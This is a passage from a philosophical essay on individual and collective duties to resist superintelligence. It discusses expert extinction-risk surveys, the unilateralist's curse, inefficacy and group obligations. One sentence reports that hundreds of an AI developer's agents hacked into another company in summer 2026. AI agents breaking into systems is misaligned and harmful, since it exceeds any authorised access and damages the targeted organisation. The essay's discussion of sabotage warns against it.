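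Critics have also attacked the wording of the AI Impacts surveys. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how the 2023 survey framed its question about extinction. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader replies that four different wordings produced similar answers that year. The share of researchers who saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 38% to 51% depending on the wording, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on that survey. The reply is only partly convincing, because every version asked people to think about extreme outcomes. When another study asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to name their main concern in their own words, only 3% named existential risk, according to Portfolio. But someone can think extinction has a 10% chance and still worry more about deepfakes, which already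 exist.

### What a layperson may infer

AI Impacts sent survey invitations to 19,874 addresses, and only about a tenth of the recipients replied. Worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. Of the 1,489 who answered one of three versions of the question about extinction, 51% gave a figure of at least 10%. Even on the extreme assumption that everyone else invited thought the risk was zero, these roughly 760 researchers would make up one in 26 of those invited. A sensible passenger would wait for another plane if one in 26 aircraft engineers gave theirs at least a 10% chance of crashing.

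A layperson can also allow for the possibility that the worried experts are wrong. Suppose she is 90% sure that there is no danger, and puts the remaining 10% on the view that the chance of extinction is 10%. Her estimate should then be 1%. To bring it down to one in a million, she would have to be 99.999% sure that the worried experts are wrong, and it is hard to see how a layperson could be so sure.

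A group can't create a duty to resist a technology just by predicting a catastrophe. If a sect predicts that the world is about to end, nobody has to act on it, because people can be extremely confident that the sect is wrong. It has no relevant knowledge, and similar predictions have always failed. AI researchers do have relevant knowledge, but being able to build AI doesn't make them good at forecasting extinction, and nobody has a record of success at that. Someone deciding whether to resist AI should trust their forecasts less than she trusts engineers' judgments about a bridge, but much more than she trusts the sect's prediction.

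She should also avoid counting the same opinion twice. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the AI Impacts survey question, but warns that their answers probably reflect published surveys and choices that developers made in training. Someone who has read the survey therefore learns almost nothing new when a chatbot gives the same figure. The survey may also be out of date, because the researchers answered it about a year and a half before the summer of 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked into another company.

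Premise 1 is therefore reasonable as a claim about the evidence on AI. A layperson who puts the risk at around 1% doesn't have to settle the disputes about one-in-a-million risks before she acts. But it is harder to infer from the surveys what she should do. When AI Impacts asked researchers which pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose faster, 29% the current pace and 34% slower. The researchers agreed much more about safety research, with 72% wanting more of it. Someone who simply followed expert opinion would therefore have a better case for demanding more safety research than for demanding a pause.

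### The unilateralist's curse

Even someone who has studied the evidence carefully has a special reason to hesitate before acting alone. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine that twenty countries can each cool the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks it would do more good than harm and goes ahead, cooling the planet for everyone.

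Suppose that the plan is harmful, and that every country wants what is best for the world. Each country makes its own estimate of the plan's effects, with some error. Most will see that the plan is harmful and hold back, but that doesn't stop the others. Whether the plan goes ahead therefore depends on the most optimistic country rather than the average one. The more countries are able to act, the more likely it is that at least one will be optimistic enough to go ahead.

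If each of *N* people has an independent chance *p* of wrongly judging a harmful act to be good, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. With ten people and a 10% chance of error, the chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so there is a 65% chance that someone acts wrongly. With twenty people, that chance rises to 88%. If all ten people instead relied on the same faulty report and always made the same mistake, the chance would remain 10%.

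This is a reason for a company not to build superintelligence on its own judgment alone. If ten companies could build it and it is too dangerous, the company that most underrates the danger is likely to go first. That company may be confident only because it made the largest error. Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone acts for the common good, so the hope of profit would make it even more likely that some company builds it. But AI companies read the same research and hire one another's staff, so their errors are probably not independent, which would weaken the argument.

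The same reasoning applies to a saboteur who tries to stop the company. Suppose 1,000 people could each disable an important data centre, and each has only a 0.1% chance of wrongly concluding that this would help humanity. There is a 63% chance that at least one of them will act on that mistake. Bostrom and colleagues say the same problem arises in reverse when one party can block an initiative, as in the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution that the other four support. A saboteur could answer that a company can rebuild a data centre but nobody can reverse extinction, and Bostrom and colleagues agree that the curse is worse when an act is irreversible. But sabotage can kill people, which is also irreversible. The saboteur may be right, but his confidence is only weak evidence that he is.

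Public persuasion largely avoids the curse because a mistaken campaigner can't get her way unless other people agree with her. If the same ten people, each with a 10% chance of error, go ahead only when at least six vote in favour, the chance of a wrong decision falls from 65% to about 0.015%. Real voters influence one another, so a persuasive campaigner can spread her mistake, but her opponents have a chance to correct it. Persuasion doesn't avoid the curse if the message is dangerous. In the late 1970s the staff of *The Progressive* magazine worked out the mechanism of a hydrogen bomb and published it to encourage public scrutiny of nuclear policy, and nobody could make it secret again.

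### When to defer to other people

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. Two of the three ways they suggest of doing this are sharing information and reasoning before anyone acts, though people may still disagree afterwards, and correcting one's own estimates. To make the correction, someone about to act alone should ask what the act is probably worth if everybody else who could do it has judged it a mistake. The forum post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that, because agents can correct in this way, the curse doesn't affect every kind of agent, though people often assume it does. But few people can make the correction accurately, especially when they don't know how many others have considered the same act.

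The remaining method is to keep one's own opinion but let the group decide, by following existing laws, holding a vote, or acting only if one thinks the group would vote for it. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. The pause ended the following February, when a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines for continuing the work.

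It matters who votes, because a vote among AI companies would leave out almost everyone in danger, as well as anyone who could have built such a company but decided that the technology was too dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues recognise both problems and leave open who should take part. National laws don't fully solve the problem either, because the country with the most favourable view of a technology may allow it when all the others refuse.

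A more general objection is that deference can protect a bad status quo. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most officials who could have leaked them presumably thought that doing so would be wrong, so a vote among those officials would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly favour their principle, but they reply that people may remember the successful mavericks and forget the rest, and that a vote that included outsiders might have supported Ellsberg. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses their admission against them.

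That reply helps with Ellsberg, but deferring to existing institutions is little use when they have made no decision. If no law restricts superintelligence, a citizen who merely obeys the law leaves the decision to the most optimistic company. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest a rule that would suit her better, which is to press for a majority vote and then accept the result. They meant a vote among those able to act, but if everyone at risk could vote, following the rule would be much the same as fulfilling Rawls's duty to help create a just institution.

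## Whether one person's action can make a difference

A citizen may accept that AI companies are wronging everyone and that she should press for a public decision, yet doubt that her own effort matters. A treaty on superintelligence would need the support of millions of people, who will probably succeed or fail whether or not she joins them. According to premise 5, she has a duty to resist anyway.

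### The Sunday driver

In *It's Not My Fault* (2005), the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued that no defensible moral principle obliges a man not to drive a gas-guzzling car for fun on a Sunday afternoon. His drive isn't enough to cause global warming, which will happen without it. As Freiman recounts in *Is It All For Nothing* (2023), Sinnott-Armstrong rejected several arguments that the drive is wrong. One is that the man might set a bad example, but few people will copy him, and he could always go out at night. Another is that it would be bad if everyone did the same, but that reasoning would also make it wrong to play baseball, since nobody would grow food if everyone played all day. Sinnott-Armstrong allows that it may be morally better not to drive, but he thinks the real duty is to get governments to act.

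The inefficacy problem arises when many acts together decide an outcome but no single act seems to change it. Just as one person's driving seems to cause no climate harm, one person's resistance to a technology seems to prevent none. Nefsky notes in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations* that a government's decision is unlikely to depend on one ordinary person's signature or presence at a protest. A march of 100,000 people would look the same with 99,999. Freiman puts the chance of casting the deciding vote in an American presidential election at roughly one in 60 million.

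The problem is, if anything, worse for resistance. Warren Quinn held that harming people is harder to justify than failing to help them. If he was right, the fact that one person's action makes no difference should excuse someone who stays home from a march even more easily than it excuses the driver.

### A small chance of a large effect

Peter Singer, Derek Parfit and Shelly Kagan reply that a small chance of a large effect can matter as much as the certainty of a small one. In *The Problem of Insignificant Hands*, Hindriks retells Kagan's example of a butcher who orders another crate of factory-farmed chickens each time he has sold 25. If each crate holds 25 chickens, 24 of every 25 customers change nothing, but the 25th causes 25 more chickens to suffer. A customer who doesn't know her place in the sequence has a one-in-25 chance of causing that suffering, so the expected harm of her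 purchase is one chicken's suffering. In general, if one act in every *N* triggers a change worth *N* units, each act has an expected value of one unit.

Suppose that a million people campaigning together would cut the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. With eight billion people alive, that would save 80 million lives in expectation, or an average of 80 per campaigner. Even if the campaign achieves nothing until the millionth person joins, someone with a one-in-a-million chance of being that person still saves 80 lives in expectation by joining. It would be hard to justify refusing to join just to keep a few weekends free.

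Hardly any of this benefit goes to the campaigner herself. Her average share of the campaign's effect lowers her own chance of dying by one in 100 million. If she has 40 years left to live, that adds about 13 seconds to her life expectancy. A purely selfish person would therefore not campaign, even if she were terrified of AI.

The other eight billion people each gain about as little as she does, and the figure of 80 lives comes from adding those gains together. A contractualist who compares people's complaints one at a time won't add them, and will instead weigh a few weekends of her time against a few seconds of expected life for any other person. Comparing general rules instead of single acts can give a different answer. Under a rule that required a million people to campaign, each of them would give up those weekends, and everyone would gain about five months of expected life. People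 at risk could reasonably object to a rule that let all the campaigners stay home.

### Knowing that the threshold is far away

The 80 lives are an average over all the campaigners. Someone deciding whether to join needs to know her marginal effect, the difference she would make given what everyone else does. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences*, shows that average and marginal effects can be very different. He imagines a man who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. A neighbour burns the rest in a stove. If the man ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. A customer who knows all this can see that buying a T-shirt has almost no chance of causing him to print more.

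The surplus T-shirts act as a buffer between what one customer does and what the man produces. Budolfson thinks the meat industry has buffers too, such as the unsold meat that supermarkets pass on for dog food. These buffers needn't be large, as long as people can rely on them. A candidate's reliable lead in an election is a similar buffer.

Suppose a government will sign a treaty only if a million citizens write to demand it, and the treaty would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. One citizen's letter changes the result only if exactly 999,999 other people write, so its value depends on how many others she expects to write. The table shows that value for three forecasts, treating every number within each range as equally likely.

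| How many others she expects to write | Chance that her letter decides the matter | Expected lives saved by her letter |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 to 1.5 million | One in a million | 80 |
| 900,000 to 1.1 million | One in 200,000 | 400 |
| 200,000 to 400,000 | None | None |

Her letter could be worth five times the average or nothing at all. Nobody can tell which without knowing something about the campaign, so the formula alone can't prove that she has a duty to write.

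In *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell points out that arguments about buffers work only if other people's behaviour is stable or easy to predict. T-shirt sales may stay the same for years, but social movements set out to change what people do. Someone considering joining one for moral reasons should suspect that others are too. This is a good reply in the case of AI, where most Americans tell pollsters that development is too fast but few have acted, so nobody can be sure that a campaign with 300,000 supporters won't soon have a million.

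Uncertainty doesn't restore the figure of 80 lives, though. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues that people seldom know where the thresholds are or how close they are to one. Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, replies that such ignorance doesn't automatically give anyone a strong reason to act. A citizen who has no idea how many others will write can't rule out that her letter is worthless.

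But it matters how many people would write if they believed they had a duty to. If only 400,000 would, they couldn't get the treaty even by acting together, so it is not very troubling if they have no duty to write. If two million would, they could get it, and none of them can be confident that the threshold is out of reach.

A campaigner also has to consider whether the treaty would make people safer. Chappell complains that some arguments against voting are presented as claims about inefficacy but are really doubts about which result would be better, and these would apply equally to someone whose vote was certain to be decisive. Suppose a citizen thinks the treaty has a 60% chance of cutting the risk by one percentage point and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, perhaps by driving the work into secret laboratories. The average value of joining the campaign then falls from 80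 lives to 16. If she thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, it falls to zero. For many people who worry about AI, this uncertainty may be a better reason to hesitate than the number of other people involved.

### Tiny chances and drops of water

Nefsky doubts that tiny chances of making a difference can explain people's duties, and she compares two women to show why. Ms. Lavish heats an indoor swimming pool, often flies away for the weekend, and drives her SUV along a scenic highway most Sundays. Ms. Green lives in a tiny apartment, doesn't use air conditioning, and occasionally drives an old Toyota to the woods to hike. If the expected harm of one drive is too small to outweigh the driver's pleasure, neither woman does anything wrong. If it is large enough, both do wrong, because Green's trip might produce the same emissions as one of Lavish's drives and give her no more pleasure.

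The same problem arises for campaigning. If an afternoon's work saves several lives in expectation, a woman who has campaigned for 50 weekends does wrong by spending the next one at the beach. If it saves none, someone who never helps does nothing wrong. Neither verdict seems right. Nefsky thinks a solution has to leave people some latitude, as an imperfect duty does. Someone who prefers to calculate expected value could answer that a duty to rescue people has limits, and that after 50 weekends the woman has already given a great deal. But that limit comes from what she has given up, so the calculation no longer settles what she must do.

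Nefsky also discusses acts that seem too small to matter even if they have some effect. Her paper *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* adapts an example of Parfit's in which 10,000 people each have a pint of water and 10,000 others are suffering from thirst in the desert. If everyone with a pint pours it into a water cart, they can relieve the suffering. But one pint shared among 10,000 people gives each only about a drop, too little to feel. Nefsky thinks one more pint may make no difference to anyone. Kagan and others object that if no drop ever made a difference, 10,000 drops couldn't either.

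One campaigner's share of a reduction in risk lowers each person's chance of death by one in 100 million, and people can benefit from that without noticing it. If a campaign prevents extinction, the people it saves gain the rest of their lives. The difficulty for a campaigner is her small chance of deciding the result, rather than the size of the result.

### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky's own solution is that an act can help bring about a result without making a difference to it. For example, someone who votes for the winner of an election can help elect her, even if she would have won by thousands of votes anyway. Asker explains that on this account an act can help if, when the person does it, the result might still fail to happen partly because too few people act, and might still happen partly because enough people do.

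To illustrate this, Asker imagines passengers bailing out a sinking ship with buckets. If it is uncertain whether they will bail fast enough, each bucketful can help. But if the ship has pumps that are certain to start in time, the bailing is unnecessary, even if the passengers empty the ship before the pumps start. A letter supporting a treaty can help in the same way as a bucketful in the first case, as long as the treaty might fail for lack of public support and might succeed if enough people demand it.

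Asker doubts that this gives people a strong enough reason to act. According to Nefsky, the strength of the reason depends on how much is at stake, how large a contribution the act makes, and perhaps how uncertain the result is. One letter is a very small contribution, and a treaty may depend mostly on a few heads of government. Asker can't see why a small expected contribution should count for more than a small expected difference. This seems right. Nefsky shows that writing a letter needn't be pointless, but a person can have some reason to do something without having a duty to do it.

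On Hindriks's account, the reason becomes a duty when a person's act would raise the chance of success by enough, the overall chance is high enough, and she has adequate grounds for believing both. How much is enough depends on what is at stake and how much the act would burden her. Shoppers who have spent an hour looking for a child's lost teddy bear are allowed to give up when their chances become poor, but they would have to keep looking at the same odds if the child herself were lost. On this account, a very small chance of preventing extinction could be enough to create a duty, though Hindriks doesn't say how small.

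He also thinks people needn't contribute to a hopeless effort. In his example, three hikers meet a fourth who will die of thirst unless all three give her their water. If one refuses and nothing will change his mind, the other two may keep their water. But if he might listen, they should try to persuade him. Someone who thinks a campaign has too few supporters to succeed may therefore still have a duty to recruit more.

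### Freiman's dilemma

Sinnott-Armstrong and Budolfson say that people don't have to cut their own emissions but must support better climate policy. Freiman argues that they can't consistently hold both views. Budolfson's principle is that nobody has to do something she knows would be a burden to her unless its effects on people's welfare, or some other moral consideration, give her a significant reason to do it. Freiman thinks that if this principle excuses someone who goes for a Sunday drive, it also excuses a citizen who takes no part in politics.

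A single vote or marcher is about as unlikely to change the climate as a single drive. Political action is also costly, because a voter who wants to help has to find out what the candidates propose and whether it would work, and then overcome her own biases. Freiman cites a 2009 poll in which just 24% of Americans knew what "cap and trade" meant. (It is a system in which companies buy and sell permits to pollute.)

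Sinnott-Armstrong and Budolfson also cannot easily find another moral reason that applies only to politics. If it is unfair to leave voting to other people, it is also unfair to leave cutting emissions to them. The political theorist Julia Maskivker argues that people must join in a collective rescue when the burden on them is small, even if their own part is inconsequential. Freiman replies that this duty would also require people to cut their emissions.

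So if futility excuses people from cutting emissions, it excuses them from political action as well. Freiman takes no position on whether it excuses either. A defender of premise 5 can therefore accept his whole argument and conclude that futility excuses neither. But then she can't tell the Sunday driver that driving for fun is harmless as long as he votes. She may also have to ask people who use chatbots to close their accounts, although one subscription hardly matters to an AI company.

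She could instead look for a difference between the two kinds of action. Budolfson suggests that a vote has some chance of deciding an election, whereas a driver has no real chance of causing a climate disaster. While emissions are rising, if the driver doesn't push them past a dangerous level, someone else will a moment later. Voting ends on a set date, so no later vote can replace a missing one. Freiman answers that the chance of deciding an election is too small to matter. He says a licensed pilot may fly a helicopter for fun despite the tiny chance that she will crash into a school assembly.

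Freiman's answer is less convincing when the stakes are as high as extinction. Suppose that electing one presidential candidate would lower the risk of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point, saving 800,000 lives in expectation. If one vote has a one-in-60-million chance of deciding the election, voting for that candidate is worth as much as a one-in-75 chance of saving one person's life. Many people would give up a Saturday for that. If the pilot had the same one-in-60-million chance of killing 300 children, the expected harm would be only one 200,000th of a life.

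Multiplying tiny chances by enormous stakes can lead to absurd conclusions, as in Pascal's wager. But one voter's chance of deciding an election is tiny because millions of people share the decision, and a win for one of the candidates is a realistic outcome. It is more doubtful that a president could lower the risk of extinction by even that much.

Some acts change nothing because someone else would do the same thing anyway. Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, calls this pre-emption. In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a chemist called George knows that if he refuses a job developing chemical weapons, another scientist will take it. Expected value gives George no reason to refuse, because he has no chance of preventing the research. Pre-emption affects drivers too. The philosopher John Broome estimated the expected harm of a drive in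 an SUV at $1, but Venkatesh thinks the figure is lower, since other people may burn some of the fuel that one driver saves.

Cancelling a chatbot subscription may likewise do little if the company is short of computing power and another customer is waiting. But when one person doesn't write to a legislator, no one else writes instead. Someone might therefore use a chatbot and campaign against its maker without being inconsistent. Hindriks defends a similar view about driving for fun. If a government is already leaning towards a ban, a campaigner may raise the chance of one considerably, while leaving her own car at home achieves almost nothing. This avoids Freiman's dilemma only if campaigning has better prospects than abstaining, which people have to check in each case.

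### People with more influence

Budolfson has another argument for treating politics differently. He imagines people caught in a stampede, each holding a button. If more than half of them press their buttons, everyone will stop safely. Nobody is obliged to be the only one who stops running, because the others would trample her, but everyone should press the button. Freiman replies that pressing a button takes a second, whereas preparing to vote takes hours or days. He doubts that anyone would be obliged to spend all Saturday pressing the button for a one-in-60-million chance of stopping the stampede.

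His reply doesn't excuse anyone from easy forms of resistance. A person who has already read about AI can sign a petition in a minute, and Budolfson's principle applies only to burdensome acts. But most of the burden Freiman describes comes from becoming informed, and someone who signs without knowing what she is asking for might do harm.

A campaigner can also persuade other people to join. If each new member recruits half a person on average, she eventually adds two members, counting herself, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. If each recruits 0.9 people, she adds ten. Joining is then ten times as valuable as it would be if she recruited no one, but it still has no value if the campaign has no hope. Sinnott-Armstrong also thinks people overrate their influence on their friends and neighbours. If he is wrong, the Sunday driver can influence people too, by selling his car and telling them why.

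Some people have too much influence to claim that their actions make no difference. The United States Senate has 100 members, and a treaty needs the support of two thirds of those present. In a close vote, a senator's chance of casting the deciding vote may be better than one in 100. A minister who oversees AI, or a scientist whom journalists often quote, can also affect what happens without mass support. These people have a much stronger duty to act than a farmer does, if only because an hour of their work is likely to achieve more, but premise 5 is also about the farmer.

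### Reasons that do not depend on results

George might still refuse the job in chemical weapons. If he thinks such weapons are evil, working on them would betray his principles. His integrity therefore gives him a reason to refuse, whether or not he can stop the research.

It is also plausible that people shouldn't join in a wrong even if their part makes no difference. In another of Parfit's examples, each of a thousand torturers turns a dial that increases an electric shock by an amount too small for the victim to feel. Together, the increases leave him in agony. Parfit suggested that each turn may be wrong because of the harm all the turns do together. Nefsky asks why one torturer's turn should count towards that harm if the victim would suffer just as much without it. The question is fair, but hardly anyone would conclude that the torturers may continue.

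Both are reasons to keep out of something bad, and it is harder to use them to show that people must join something good. Someone with a pint of water for the thirsty could say that keeping it would be unfair to everyone who gave theirs. Nefsky objects that fairness can't explain why this person should add her pint unless it could play a significant part in relieving the thirst. Pouring it onto the sand would be just as great a sacrifice, but no one would call that doing her share.

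People may also protest to show those in danger the respect that a reckless company denies them. This is a reason to speak as well as to abstain. But on this view, one sincere letter might express enough respect for a lifetime, and it wouldn't matter whether the legislator who received it could do anything about the danger.

Integrity gives a woman who has told everyone that AI may kill her children more reason to act, because it would be odd for her to believe that and do nothing. It gives no reason to her neighbour, who has never thought about the subject, or to the farmer, who has no part in AI to give up. If the farmer has a duty to do more than write a letter, it must be because what she does might help.

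## What groups owe and what each member owes

A farmer's letter might help a little, but only governments or a very large movement could stop superintelligence. The duty to resist might therefore belong to humanity as a whole, or to organised bodies such as states, rather than to the farmer herself. She would then have something to do only because she is a member.

### Strangers who could stop an assault

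In 1970 the American philosopher Virginia Held imagined bystanders watching one person beat another to death. None of them could stop the attacker alone, but two or more could almost certainly subdue him without serious injury to themselves. If they all just watch, she thinks we would consider them morally responsible for failing to act as a group.

In *Joint Moral Duties*, Schwenkenbecher (2014) explains why this is puzzling. Only agents can have duties, and nobody has a duty to do what she can't do. The bystanders together weren't an agent, because they had no way to make decisions as a group, and no single bystander could stop the attacker. So it seems that nobody had a duty to stop him.

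Schwenkenbecher answers that the bystanders have the duty jointly. Strangers can act together without forming an organisation, as eight passers-by did in 2011 when they lifted a burning car off a trapped motorcyclist. Each bystander must therefore do her part, unless she has good reason to believe that too few others will help or that enough are already helping. If there are six bystanders and the rescue needs four, nobody may walk away assuming that the other five will manage.

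But Schwenkenbecher doesn't think this argument gives humanity a joint duty. To have one, people must have a definite goal, know who belongs to the group, and be able to act together fairly easily. It must also be obvious what each of them should do. With AI, the world's eight billion people meet at most one of these conditions, since they may have the goal of staying alive.

In her later work, Schwenkenbecher is more willing to attribute duties to large groups. She argues in *Structural Injustice and Massively Shared Obligations* that scattered, unorganised people can often share a duty if they can carry it out through "distributive" collective action. This presumably includes boycotts and mass letter-writing campaigns, in which people can do their parts separately.

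### What to do on Monday morning

Suppose a nurse decides that nobody should build superintelligence without public approval. What she should do may depend on who has the duty to prevent people from building it without that approval.

Stephanie Collins argues in *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013) that a group can have duties only if it has enough structure to act. When no such group exists, individuals have a duty to take steps towards forming one, which then acquires the duty to deal with the problem. On this view, the nurse should look for an organisation to join, or start one. Collins (2019) adds that people should signal their willingness to work together, which the nurse could do by telling her colleagues that she will help if they will.

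In *The Feasibility of Collectives' Actions*, Lawford-Smith (2012) also thinks a group needs a decision procedure. In her example, four men from a removal company drop a piano on a child. The company must lift it, so each man must take a share of the weight that suits his strength, unless he reasonably believes that one of the others won't help. If the others run away, he doesn't have to try to lift a piano he can't move alone, but he should try to bring them back.

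She sees a difficulty for Collins. Nobody can form a group alone, so the nurse's duty to form one seems to depend on whether other people will join. But the nurse can send the first message without anyone's help, so the problem is smaller than it looks. In *What 'We'?* (2015), Lawford-Smith requires little more of a group than shared goals, a procedure for assigning tasks, and at least two people who accept both. The nurse and a friend could meet these conditions by Monday evening. But their group couldn't stop an AI company, so they would need to join forces with a much larger group.

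On Schwenkenbecher's view, the nurse must first find out whether she and others can act together. If they can't, she should try to make joint action possible or do whatever else would help, such as writing to her member of Parliament.

Wringe (2014) argues in *From Global Collective Obligations to Institutional Obligations* that humanity itself can have a duty. He imagines someone starving in a failed state, where neither her neighbours nor her government can help. If she still has a right to food, somebody must have a duty to provide it, and Wringe concludes that humanity is the "obligation-bearer of last resort". People alive today aren't organised to act as one, but he thinks it is enough that they could be. Each person must then promote, as far as she can, the kinds of organisation that would let humanity do its duty. The nurse might support national regulators as well as a treaty, since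 Wringe doesn't assume that one body must do everything.

Lawford-Smith and Wringe disagree about what a group can do. Lawford-Smith argues that the German army had no duty to overthrow Hitler, because informers made it too dangerous for any soldier to start planning a coup. Wringe replies that the army as an institution could deserve blame even if no individual soldier did. Some officers tried to kill Hitler in July 1944, and the regime executed many of those involved, so a coup was possible but far too dangerous to demand of anyone. Campaigning in Leeds for a treaty is much safer, and the nurse can begin without settling this dispute.

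The nurse would do much the same on all these views. Wringe complains that Collins seems to treat the duty to organise as a brute fact, whereas his own view can explain it by humanity's duty. But Rawls's duty to help create just institutions and the duty to rescue also explain it. The nurse can therefore accept her own duties without believing that humanity has any.

Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, discusses harms such as climate change, which result from many people's uncoordinated acts. Kahn argues that individuals should investigate the problem and then support a party, put pressure on the government or found a new organisation, depending on which is likely to work. Their aim should be an institution that reliably prevents the harm, because a government can divide the burden fairly and assure people that others will do their share. Once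 that institution exists, they must do what it requires of them and check that it does its job.

Kahn thinks that if serious harm is close and no institution will be ready in time, people should also stop contributing to the harm, as long as stopping could still help. An AI investor, for example, might have to sell now as well as campaign for a law.

### Responsibility without blame

Many people who contribute to a danger do nothing that would ordinarily count as wrong. The philosopher Iris Marion Young dealt with this problem in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), using the example of Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat and can't find another she can afford. Landlords, employers and planners have all helped make housing scarce, mostly by following accepted rules, so Sandy can't point to one person who has wronged her.

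On Young's "social connection model", everyone who takes part in the processes that produce an injustice shares responsibility for working with others to change them. This responsibility concerns what people should do from now on and doesn't imply guilt. Schwenkenbecher (2013) quotes Young's remark that responsibility is "more outcome oriented" than duty, and notes that Young thought responsibility left people more discretion.

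Young suggested that people consider four things when deciding what to do: how much power they have over the process, how much they benefit from it (which she called privilege), what interest they have in changing it, and whether they belong to groups that can already act together (their collective ability). AI doesn't fit her model perfectly, because identifiable executives make many of the important decisions. Young thought ordinary blame was still appropriate for people who directly do wrong, so her model is more useful for everyone else.

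| Person | Power | Privilege | Interest in change | Collective ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor in an AI company | Can sell shares and perhaps vote them | Profits if the company grows | Survival, against lower returns | Pension funds and shareholder groups |
| Chatbot user | Can cancel one subscription | Gets a useful tool | Survival, against losing the tool | Boycotts and professional bodies |
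| Voter in a country that develops AI | Has one vote and a representative to write to | May gain from jobs and tax revenue | Survival, against slower growth | Parties, unions and churches |
| Farmer in a country with no say | Almost none | Has gained little so far | Survival, against later cures | Farmers' associations and her own government |

All of these people would die in an extinction, so interest distinguishes them less than it would in most injustices. Power and collective ability therefore matter most. The manager of a large pension fund could ask an AI company to accept independent inspection and sell the fund's shares if it refused. She may have another reason to act. Lichtenberg points out in *Negative Duties, Positive Duties, and the "New Harms"* that someone who has helped cause a harm has a reason to put it right that a bystander lacks.

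A user has little power alone but can gain some by joining others. Lichtenberg mentions that in the 1790s more than 300,000 people in England, out of about eight million, boycotted sugar to try to abolish the slave trade. But it took an Act of Parliament in 1807 to abolish the British trade, which suggests that users should also act as voters.

Young thought that victims also share responsibility, because they often have the greatest interest in change. This sounds harsh when applied to a farmer who has gained nothing from AI and can't vote in the countries that build it. But she has so little power that she might do enough by supporting an association that asks her own government to press for a treaty.

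Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to Young's book, objected that people who ignore such a responsibility for years do deserve blame. The opposite problem is blaming an individual for a campaign that failed because other people wouldn't join it. Kahn avoids both problems by giving individuals a duty to take steps towards a solution, rather than responsibility for achieving it. The fund manager fails in this duty if she never raises the subject, whereas the farmer hasn't failed just because no treaty follows.

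### When only 200 people turn up

Suppose a country will hold a referendum on joining a treaty, and campaigners need 10,000 hours of work to persuade enough voters. They ask 1,000 people to give ten hours each, but only 200 turn up. Whether those 200 should do more depends partly on how their hours combine to affect the result.

| How the work counts | Result if the 200 give ten hours each | What would finish the job |
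|---|---|---|
| Every hour does equal good | A fifth of the benefit | 50 hours each, or 800 more people |
| Nothing is gained before 10,000 hours | No benefit | 50 hours each, or 800 more people |
| Each person can contribute only ten hours | No benefit until 1,000 take part | 800 more people |

Under Lawford-Smith's rules, if every hour does some good, all 1,000 people should do their share, whatever they expect from the others. If the job needs every one of them, someone who reasonably believes that others will stay home is excused from her ten hours, though she should still try to persuade them. The middle case is the hardest, because 200 people could finish the job if they were willing to work five times as long.

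The philosopher Liam Murphy thinks the 200 needn't make up for the 800 who did nothing. In his view, a duty to help others is a shared project, and nobody has to give more than they would if everyone did their part. The 200 therefore owe ten hours each. It seems unfair that people who have done their share should lose another 40 hours because others did nothing.

Singer and other critics reply with cases such as one in which two adults stand beside a pond where two children are drowning. One adult pulls out a child, and the other walks away. On Murphy's view, the rescuer has now done her share and has no duty to save the second child. This is very hard to believe, since her complaint is against the man who left and not the child. Murphy can say that leaving the child would show a terrible character, but most people would say that it was wrong.

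The 200 volunteers likewise have a complaint against the 800 rather than against the people in danger. If 40 more hours each would win a treaty that substantially reduced the risk of extinction, it would be hard to justify stopping at ten. But if only 20 people turned up, each would have to work 500 hours, or about 12 full-time weeks, and two people would have to work 5,000 hours each. At some point the sacrifice becomes too great to require, even though the rest of the country is to blame for the shortfall.

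Recruiting may be a better use of the volunteers' extra time. Suppose it takes two hours to recruit someone who will work ten. Finding 800 people would take 1,600 hours, or eight for each of the original 200, so each would work 18 hours in total instead of 50. Recruiting saves them work as long as finding each new person takes less than ten hours. A campaign could also ask people to pledge ten hours on condition that 999 others do the same, so that nobody wastes time if too few sign up.

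Kahn suggests another way to prepare for shirkers, by giving the duty to more people than the job needs. In her example, 20 people release one chemical into a lake, 30 release another and 40 release a third. Each chemical is harmless alone, but together they produce a gas that kills six people. A principle of Parfit's would require only the 20 to stop, since they are the smallest group that could prevent the deaths. Kahn objects that this singles them out unfairly and fails if even one of them disobeys. She would ask all 90 to stop, unless they have a strong reason not to.

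Advanced AI similarly needs money, chips and skilled staff. Withholding any one of these might be enough to stop development, but relying on a single group to do so would be risky. In the referendum campaign, an organiser who needs 1,000 people and expects one in five to turn up should ask 5,000.

People can give one another an excuse for doing nothing. If all 1,000 agree beforehand to stay home, each has excellent evidence that her ten hours would be wasted. Lawford-Smith accepts that none of them would then be to blame for staying home, but she blames them for making the agreement. Friends who keep assuring one another that nobody will ever do anything about AI are doing something similar, if less deliberately.

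### How much of a life

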